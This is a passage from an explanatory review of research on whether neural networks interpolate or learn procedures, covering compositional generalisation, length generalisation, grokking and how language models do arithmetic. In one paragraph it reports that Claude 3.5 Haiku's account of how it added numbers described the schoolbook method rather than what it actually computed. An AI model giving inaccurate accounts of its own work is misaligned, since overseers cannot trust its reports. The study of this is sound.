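When a model writes out the running parity, every step is one of four familiar cases, so a defender of the interpolation account could fairly call each step interpolation, though "looking up" would describe it better. But the model doesn't derive its answer for a new 40-bit string from the answers to similar strings. The interpolation account predicts success from how densely the training set covers similar strings, yet once the model knows the four cases, adding more of those strings wouldn't make its answer more reliable.

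The model gets the right answer because it works through the bits in order, combining the previous result with the next bit at each step. This is a procedure, even if the network learned its one instruction by memorising a four-row table. A computer chip also combines two bits with a circuit equivalent to such a table, and we wouldn't normally say that the chip interpolates between earlier calculations.

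This supports the program view only partly. In most of the theorems, people worked out the procedure and the network learned to carry it out. The stronger claim, that training finds short programs from answers alone, fails for long parities when the training methods are standard.

The network may also learn something short of a true loop. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues found that a model trained to trace loops in six written steps failed when the task needed twelve. It did better when each step could use only the question and the latest result, which forces the model to treat every step alike. With this format and random gaps between the bits, Transformers trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. A program that repeats an exact step has no such limit, but if each step is slightly unreliable, long inputs can fail, just as a model that rarely misreads a letter can still get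 a long cipher wrong.

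## Recombining known parts in new ways

A model that writes out a running parity repeats one step, but most problems need several different operations, often in combinations missing from the training data. *Compositional generalisation* means handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Chollet expects networks to fail at this, whereas a network that has learned a program should be able to reuse its parts. CLIP's success with unfamiliar combinations of objects is evidence for reuse, but researchers can fully control the training data only in artificial tasks.

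### Learning to jump twice

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are poor models of the mind because they can't recombine what they know systematically. Someone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions:

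jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

SCAN has 13 words and 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on different parts of it and tested them on the rest.

| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
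| "Turn left" alone, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, other actions in all combinations | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

On random splits, a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. The gap between "turn left" and "jump" arises because, in the training data, the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of commands such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only in the translation of the single word "jump". In the network's internal representation, "run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" was not close to any other command.

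Lake and Baroni concede that the network may have lacked evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Eight of them raised accuracy to 38.3%, and 32 raised it to 88.4%. A learner that had the rule for "twice" should not need so many. Even the successful "turn left" network made strange mistakes. It translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". (*Jump to better conclusions*, a direct response from 2018, argued from the other side that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.)

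### Practice at recombining

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard Transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, but changed how it was trained. They trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one grammar "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous word three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. The network saw a few example translations and had to translate new instructions. Memorising the meanings was useless because they changed from task to task, but a way of working out meanings from examples and combining them carried over.

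On a grammar kept out of the network's training, people gave the answer that follows the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training data at about the human rate.

A variant that swapped the meanings of SCAN's words during training cut the error on "jump" from 99.27% to 0.22%, but it got every command wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the tasks the network practised on. Within each grammar, the network learned to apply rules to new cases, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had thought such networks couldn't do, though one could call its success on similar new grammars interpolation between grammars.

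### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested large language models on multiplication, logic puzzles, and the problem of finding the largest sum of numbers from a list when no two can be adjacent. They drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for each value and arrows from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, arrows from 7 and 9 lead to 63, which splits into the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Arrows from 7 and 4 lead to 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to 3 gives 343. Longer numbers produce deeper and wider graphs.

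GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data and failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps gave the same pattern.

To find out why, Dziri and colleagues counted how often whole pieces of a test calculation had appeared in the training data. These matches were much more common for problems that the model solved, so they concluded that it mostly matched familiar subgraphs. Part of this gap may follow from their definition, which uses the graph that the model wrote, since a piece containing a wrong value can't match anything in error-free training data. The model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications are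 stronger evidence. 82.3% of them came with at least one error in the written steps, so the model can't have obtained those answers just by following the steps.

They also sorted the errors by origin. Deeper in the graph, errors from correct operations on wrong earlier values usually outnumbered new mistakes. An unreliable procedure would also produce this pattern.

### One error in a hundred steps

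Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the answer. The chance of completing 100 steps is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step it is 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half as

$$H = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln p}$$

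where $p$ is the accuracy per step. This is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a new ability, and failure on a long problem doesn't show that the model lacks the procedure.

Dziri and colleagues used compounding to argue that Transformers may be inherently limited. But their own analysis includes a chance of recovery. If a correct calculation goes wrong at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability $c$, the chance $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps is

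$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}) \;\to\; \frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and no recovery, this falls to zero as the calculation gets longer. With $c=9\%$ instead, it levels off at 90%. Dziri and colleagues assume that $c$ is tiny because they consider only lucky recoveries. A model that checks its work can have a much larger $c$.

Checking each step before moving on works even better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved a puzzle needing just over a million moves. It gave each move to a separate model call and repeated the call until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes. If each call is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, requiring a four-vote lead cuts the error rate per step to about one in 96 million, even if all the wrong calls agree. The system would then complete a million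 steps without error about 99% of the time, using roughly four calls per step. Voting doesn't help if the model misunderstands a rule and makes the same mistake every time. People had also divided this task into steps.

Real errors aren't independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes on later ones. Larger models still showed this effect, but models trained to reason before answering did not. In a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without a chain of thought, while GPT-5 using a chain of thought could carry out more than 2,100.

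Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another account of why accuracy falls with length. They suppose that small errors in attention add up across the text, and that the model picks a wrong symbol once the total crosses a threshold. If there are two main ways to go wrong, their formula for accuracy on a task of length $c$ becomes

$$1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ is a noise rate. With $r=0.0001$, accuracy is above 99.99% at length 30, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at length 100 would give only 87% at length 30. So a sudden collapse on long problems can come from steadily accumulating noise. In about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks and three reasoning models, the formula mostly fitted well, though it failed completely in one case. A good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism, but it weakens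 the inference from a sharp drop in accuracy to a missing procedure.

### When scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether an ordinary network can learn to recombine parts without any special design. The parts were modules, each a set of weights, and adding a few modules together in chosen strengths produced a small network. The network being trained had to predict the small network's output from an input and a description of the modules used. They trained it on some combinations of modules and tested it on others.

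The learner handled new combinations almost perfectly when it had enough training combinations and a large enough network. With 16 modules, three per task, its predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the description was a list, a sentence or a set of examples. The number of training combinations it needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible combinations. A new combination may have neighbours in the training set that share all but one of its modules, but copying their answers would include the effect of a wrong module. The learner's success on new combinations is therefore evidence against Chollet's prediction.

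A larger network can also memorise more, so it isn't obvious why size should help. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network that combines the modules correctly needs a number of units proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising requires the capacity to store every combination. Going from 16 modules to 32 doubles the number of units needed to combine them, but if each task uses five modules, the number of possible sets rises from 4,368 to 201,376. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the compact solution, but in these experiments it apparently did.

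The training data also had to include every module, and none could be very rare, though a few could be especially common without doing harm. The combinations also had to connect all the modules. If A and B occur only with each other, and C and D only with each other, several rules fit the training data but give different answers for A with C. Redhardt and colleagues could check these conditions because they had generated the data themselves, but nobody knows the full list of parts in natural data. For images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that the diversity of the data, rather than its amount alone, drives success on new combinations.

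### Chain of thought with two operations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, giving BCDA. The models wrote the intermediate string before the final one.

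Training included rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate, but not shift–shift. The models made no errors on new strings with the trained pairs. On shift–shift, they always wrote the correct intermediate string but gave the right final answer only 0.01% of the time. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three and five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and fails under even moderate changes.

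The training data explain much of the shift–shift failure. In training, a first shift was always followed by a rotation, so a model could fit every example while ignoring the second instruction after a shift. With only three pairs to learn, the model could memorise them very easily, whereas memorising was difficult in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments. Adding shift–shift examples amounting to about 0.015% of the data quickly fixed the problem.

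Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on test error that grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. When the two don't overlap at all, the bound is at least twice the largest possible error, so it permits any result and can't predict failure.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that the study's model, with about 600,000 weights, is too small to support conclusions about reasoning, that the task is pure calculation with no chance to try another approach, and that the study makes no comparison with people. The objection about size is somewhat weaker now, because the paper's revised version reports similar results for models of up to three billion weights trained from scratch. It also reports similar trends in existing models of eight billion and 14 billion weights after further training on the letter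 tasks, though such narrow training could teach a large model the same shortcut.

The objection about trying another approach seems stronger, because a model escapes compounding errors by going back over earlier steps. Lake and Baroni's human participants departed from the rules about a fifth of the time in a simple task.

Small models can support a conclusion about large ones if it doesn't depend on how the models differ. Zhao and colleagues show that writing out steps doesn't guarantee that a model can recombine them, but they don't show that broadly trained models can't. Lake and Baroni's network was smaller than many of the models that failed here, yet it recombined words well after practising on 100,000 grammars. In these two experiments, variety in the training data seems to matter more than model size. Evidence about deployed models has to come from testing them directly. In *Yet another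 study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, a reporter for The Decoder gave GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro a leap-year question that Zhao and colleagues had used as an example of failure. Both models solved it, though one question is a very small test.

### Longer problems than those in training

*Length generalisation* means solving longer problems after training on shorter ones. Each step of a longer addition problem is familiar, since it needs only one digit from each number and a carry. The difficulty is finding the right digits, because they are farther apart in longer problems. The final digits of the two numbers are four symbols apart in 123+456 and six apart in 12345+67890.

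Attention by itself ignores order, so designers usually add a *position encoding*, a signal that depends on each symbol's place in the text. A model trained on short inputs has never received the signals for later places, or never had to use them. Designers can label matching digits with the same marker or give them the same position signal. Both methods can help a great deal, but they also give the model part of the procedure. Designers can also leave out the position encoding. A model that reads from left to right can still pick up the order, because each symbol has access only to those before it.

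Another approach is to change how the model computes. A *looped Transformer* applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation on a longer problem without more weights. Some designs tie the number of passes to the length of the input, while others choose it separately, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) explains. The survey *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes strong length generalisation when the number of passes grows with the problem, but reports that repeating the same update can stop helping when the model makes far more passes than it did in training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) criticises earlier designs for assuming that someone knows how many passes a problem needs, which is rarely true outside simple tasks. In a looped Transformer, the designer supplies the loop and training has to find only the step inside it, so success is weaker evidence that gradient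 descent finds whole programs.

More training examples of the same length may not help a model handle longer inputs. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) notes that in many cases neither model size nor the number of examples determines whether a model can do this. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, show that longer training examples can be exponentially more efficient than additional ones. Suppose a model can pass a carry through at most ten columns. It would get every ten-digit sum right, so the fault would only show on a longer sum such as 99,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry passes through eleven columns.

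Training for too long can also make language models worse at handling long texts. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), models trained with a standard recipe handled long texts best after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps, then got worse. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the decline.

### Models that extend their own range

A model that has learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits can often add 17-digit numbers, though less reliably. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this ability to train a standard Transformer with 14 million weights and no position encoding. They started with two million correct sums. In each later round, they had the model answer 50,000 new problems one digit longer than before, then trained it on its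 own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, though it was given no more correct answers from outside.

The numbers in this experiment had their last digit first, which makes addition easier because the model can work out each carry as it goes. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on every column. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000. With numbers in the usual order, errors in the model's answers became training data for the next round, and accuracy collapsed. Discarding unusually short answers, which had often skipped something, kept accuracy above 98% up to 70 digits.

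Multiplication needed stricter filtering. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different starting weights and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On problems with a five-digit and a six-digit number, individual models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers kept were correct. With both filters, models that began with numbers of up to five digits learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly. These models were trained to write out their steps. GPT-3 had been trained that way too in Dziri and colleagues' experiments, but it could not handle larger problems. With the same approach, models that began with mazes whose paths were nine moves long learned to solve mazes with paths of 30 moves.

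*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, on a simplified reasoning task, each stage of such self-training can double the number of steps a model can handle, so ten stages could take it from one step to 1,024.

A defender of the interpolation account can point out that Lee and colleagues' final model had trained on 100-digit sums, so its test problems were no longer than those it had trained on. But there are about $10^{200}$ pairs of 100-digit numbers, and 50,000 examples can't cover them densely. The model itself also produced the answers it trained on for these longer sums, by applying what it had learned from shorter ones, which is hard to explain unless it had learned a procedure. Still, people chose how quickly the sums got longer and how to filter the model's answers. The first version of the model also worked only slightly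 beyond its training range, so it had not yet learned the schoolbook method for numbers of any length.

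## What trained networks compute when they do arithmetic

A network that adds 100-digit numbers correctly must be doing something systematic, but its answers alone don't reveal what. Researchers can also look inside the network to test Chollet's claim that a Transformer guesses answers by interpolating between the sums it has seen. According to his *Deep Learning with Python*, a Transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936 will therefore get almost all new sums right but keep making occasional mistakes. Chollet puts the accuracy of large language models that don't run code at about 70%, and higher for more common digits. He attributes these errors to the network being a fixed chain of continuous transformations, which suits pattern recognition but not step-by-step logic such as place value and carrying.

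### How well do language models add?

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested language models on arithmetic and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. Seven models that did little or no reasoning before answering averaged 70% on addition. Six models that reasoned as much as possible averaged 91%. Five models took the test both ways, with these percentages correct:

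| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2 | 84.0 | 13.6 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |

Chollet's figure therefore fits models that answer immediately, though the close match is partly luck because the score depends on how long the numbers are. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and several other models on 100 random sums at each length from one to 100 digits, asking for only the answer. Most models made some mistakes by 20 digits, and only a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided a large drop in accuracy on longer sums.

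Newer models do better. In the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on multiplication in June 2026, including 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but the comparison is unreliable because the earlier marking program had rounded the correct answer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sorted arithmetic problems by the length of the numbers and the longest run of carries. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers got longer, but among problems of the same length it did not fall steadily as the runs of carries got longer. If carrying were the main difficulty, as Chollet suggests, it should have. The result counts against his suggestion, but it doesn't show what method the models use.

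### Generalising long after memorising

The best-understood case is *modular addition*, or addition on a clock face, done by a network much smaller than a language model. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 5 is 1, because the hand passes 12 and starts again. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a clock with 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested the network on the rest.

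The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 is closer to 6 than to 90. Two pairs were therefore similar only if they shared a number, but two different pairs that share a number in the same position always have different sums. A learner that copied the answers of such neighbours would get every new pair wrong, as it would with parity.

The network soon got every training pair right while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed generalisation on several algorithmic tasks in 2022 and named it grokking.

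### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network finds its answers. It first turns each number into an angle, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. Then it combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(u+v)=\cos u\cos v-\sin u\sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v)=\sin u\cos v+\cos u\sin v$$

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 5 means adding 240 degrees and 150 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.866 for 8, and −0.866 and 0.5 for 5. The identity for the cosine of a sum gives 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866, and the identity for the sine gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is one o'clock.

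To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate $c$ a score, the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the sum. In the example, 1 scores 1, while 12 and 2 both score 0.87. With 113 hours, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could easily change the result. The network avoids this by using several clocks that turn at different speeds and adding up their scores:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

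Here $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers, and $k$ is how many places the hand moves for each step of one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five waves peak at the right answer, so they add up to 5 if weighted equally. An answer that is off by one scores about −2, because most of the waves are negative there.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single clock. Replacing those units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the five clocks from the network's output reduced its performance to chance. Removing everything else from the output cut the loss by 70%, because what remained of the memorised answers was by then making the predictions slightly worse.

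They also used the five clocks to follow the network's progress during training. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 it gradually came to rely on the clocks for those pairs, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only when the memorised answers faded. Training included *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, and the clocks fit the data with smaller weights than memorising does. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure never generalised.

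This is good evidence for the program view, since training found a compact procedure from answers alone. But fitting the data was not enough to produce the procedure, and a penalty on large weights helped select it.

### A second method, with a blind spot

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock and found that a small change in design could lead to a different algorithm. A Transformer with ordinary attention can easily multiply cosines and sines, as the identities require. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network took the point halfway between the two numbers and computed the answer from that point's direction.

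On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 8 and 5 lies at 195 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The halfway points of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line a point is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices. Instead of multiplication, it needs absolute values, which ReLU units can compute exactly.

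But the method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, though their sums are 8, 10 and 12. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and the network's confidence is lower for those pairs. It compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since a pair nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. Accuracy was 32.8% when the researchers kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. The ordinary Transformer got everything right with three circles.

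A network can thus reach near-perfect accuracy by combining several methods that each fail on some inputs. Other networks learned neither of the two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single description that covers the variants. It notes that one-layer networks without attention used every available speed, while one-layer Transformers used far fewer.

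### Is moving around a circle a rule or an interpolation?

A defender of manifold interpolation can fairly point out that the network learned to place the numbers on a circle, which is a smooth, one-dimensional curve. Nearby points on the circle lead to nearby sums, so even averaging the answers to neighbouring pairs would work. If one answer is one too low and the other is one too high, the average of their directions on the circle points to the correct answer.

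However, the trained network seems to apply an exact rule to positions on a learned surface rather than average over stored pairs. The trigonometric identities hold for any two points on the circle, whether or not the training data contain a pair nearby. Training therefore has to cover all 113 numbers, but not all 12,769 pairs. The network also worked slightly better once the researchers removed what remained of its memorised answers. Moreover, which numbers are close together depends on which of the five clocks is used. For example, 8 is next to 0 on the clock with $k=14$, while 35 is next to 0 on the clock with $k=42$.

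As with sorting, a network can be continuous and still give exact answers. Its weights are only approximate. In one of the identities, two coefficients that should be equal are 44.6 and 43.6. But the network only has to give the right candidate the highest score, so small errors in the scores don't change the answer.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". But the network has no representation of 113 or any larger number, so the principle has a narrow range and the network has not learned anything like the schoolbook method.

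### Language models use waves too

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the same method in three language models trained on general text. All three represent a number from 0 to 99 by its size along a straight line and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first circle shows whether the number is odd or even, and the third shows its last digit. They call this shape a generalised helix, because a circle stretched along a line is a helix.

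To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, researchers ran it on one sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the helix point for a different number. If the model uses the helix, its answer should move towards the new sum. The replacement had 86% of the effect of copying in the model's real internal state for the new number. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms had 37% of that effect. The model's middle layers combine the two numbers' helices into a helix for the sum, and the later layers turn that into an answer.

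Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices, so they have not shown that the model uses the trigonometric identities. The method is also inexact. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, and Llama3.1-8B got 98%.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J and other models and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers. In Llama3-8B, about 1.5% of the units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of its arithmetic. Each typically responds to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one unit responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and others because the first number is even. Each adds a little to the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and together they favour 158.

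The researchers could sort 91% of the important units into such types. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that matched that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. When the model made mistakes, the relevant units were present but gave the right answer too little support. Unlike the clocks in the modular-addition network, the heuristics grew gradually through training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

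The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important units rise and fall with the same periods as the helix. A unit that follows the wave with period 10 responds to sums with particular last digits, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. If an answer ends in 8 and lies between 150 and 180, it must be 158, 168 or 178, and a few more clues identify which. The remaining dispute is whether the model first builds one representation of the sum or adds up the outputs of separate heuristics. Both groups studied models that treat a number such as 226 as a single token, so a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

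### One rough path and one exact path

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds numbers, and found a mixture of approximation and lookup, which they describe in their online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. Another path looks up the last digit of the answer, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. The estimate only has to be accurate to within about five, and the model doesn't need a separate carrying step.

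When asked how it got the answer, the model generated an explanation of the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. This explanation resembles those in its training text but does not describe what the model computed. The two paths are enough for two-digit numbers, but they would not determine the middle digits of a long sum, which may partly explain why models that answer immediately do worse on longer numbers.

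The rough path fits the interpolation account fairly well. The exact path is a lookup table, but the model also uses it in contexts far from ordinary sums. The internal feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active when the model predicts the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements. It is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can find that year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

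Likewise, in (4 + 5) × 3 the model uses the features for 4 + 5 to get an intermediate result, which it then multiplies. Memorising 100 single-digit sums is no more impressive than memorising the four cases of a running parity. But one would expect this flexible reuse from a program built out of parts, and it is hard to explain if the model only blends similar texts.

### Counting characters along a curve

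The clearest example of computation on a smooth surface comes from predicting line breaks in fixed-width text, a task that few people would think of as arithmetic. A language model has to track how many characters the line already has, compare this with the line width, and determine whether the next word fits.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a position on a twisting curve. The curve covers counts from 1 to 150 and lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Ten features mark places along it. For any given count, two or three neighbouring features are active, and blending them closely approximates the point in between, which is literally interpolation on a manifold.

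The model represents the line width on a second curve. Some attention heads (parts of a layer that each mix information separately) rotate one curve to line it up with the other at a certain offset. The match is strongest when the number of characters left falls in a particular range, and several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate. The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the internal state that represents the count with the average for a different count, which changed whether the model ended the line.

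The model thus counts, subtracts and compares, but with smooth quantities. It is also slightly imprecise. When the researchers tried to read the count from the model's early layers, they were typically off by about five characters.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeats the investigation on publicly available models, including Llama3.1-8B and the much smaller Pythia-410m. It reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

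### Why ordinary training fails on multiplication

Chollet's objection concerned place value and carrying, which long multiplication requires but modular addition and line breaking do not. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer Transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers and write the last digit of the answer first. Trained on questions and answers alone, it got about 81% of the digits right but fewer than 1% of the whole answers. A 12-layer version did no better.

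To find the digit in column $k$, counting from zero on the right, one can compute a running sum:

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+r_{k-1}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers and $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous column. The last digit of $\hat c_k$ goes into the answer, and the remaining digits are carried to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 gives 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network writes 0 and carries 1. Column 2 gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

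With four-digit numbers, the rightmost column depends on one product, while the fourth from the right depends on ten, including those that contribute through carries. The network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, which mostly depends on the rough size of the numbers. It later learned the third digit from the right, but never the four in the middle. Training had settled on a solution that didn't use some of the digits it needed, and gradient descent did not move the network to a better one.

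Two changes to the training solved the problem. In the first, the researchers began with examples that included every written step, then removed some steps at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The same small network then got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps. In the second, they never showed the network any written steps but trained some of its attention heads to predict the running sum for each column. It then reached 99% accuracy.

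Bai and colleagues also examined the first of these networks. Its first layer picks out pairs of digits, multiplies them and stores the products at different places in the text. Its second layer collects the products each column needs. The network arranges the digits 0 to 9 on two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, and waves like those in the modular-addition network describe this shape well.

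This network is a counterexample to the reason Chollet gives. It is a fixed chain of continuous transformations, yet it handles place value and carrying. It was trained on only about 80,000 of the tens of millions of possible problems, or roughly one in a thousand, so dense coverage can't explain its success. A perfect score on 1,000 problems is still consistent with an error rate of a few in a thousand. But Chollet's practical claim that training may fail to find such a procedure did hold when the network was trained only on answers. Both solutions supplied intermediate results, as in the experiments on parity. Size may matter more than the 12-layer version suggests, since Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95%.

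*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to the way people write the problem. In a single line of text, digits that must be combined are far apart. If the products of all pairs of digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, every step of the calculation involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The paper argues that researchers created the difficulty by starting from the Transformer's input format rather than from what multiplication requires. The network's small size is good evidence that the operations are simple. But, as with looped Transformers, a person supplied part of the procedure by choosing the grid and the local, repeated steps.

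## Search problems, games and discrete optimisation

Researchers can check whether a network has learned the procedure for long multiplication, because that procedure is known. Many combinatorial problems have no known fast procedure, so practical methods have to search among candidate solutions. Researchers can try to replace that search with a network or use a network to guide it.

### A graph with five nodes

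Suppose five guests, A to E, each quarrel with their neighbours in the alphabet. If we draw guests as nodes and quarrels as edges, we get the path A–B–C–D–E. A set of nodes is independent if no edge joins any two, and the *maximum independent set* is the largest such set, here A, C and E. If A and E also quarrel, the path becomes a ring and the largest independent set has two guests. Five nodes have only 32 subsets to check, but each extra node doubles the number.

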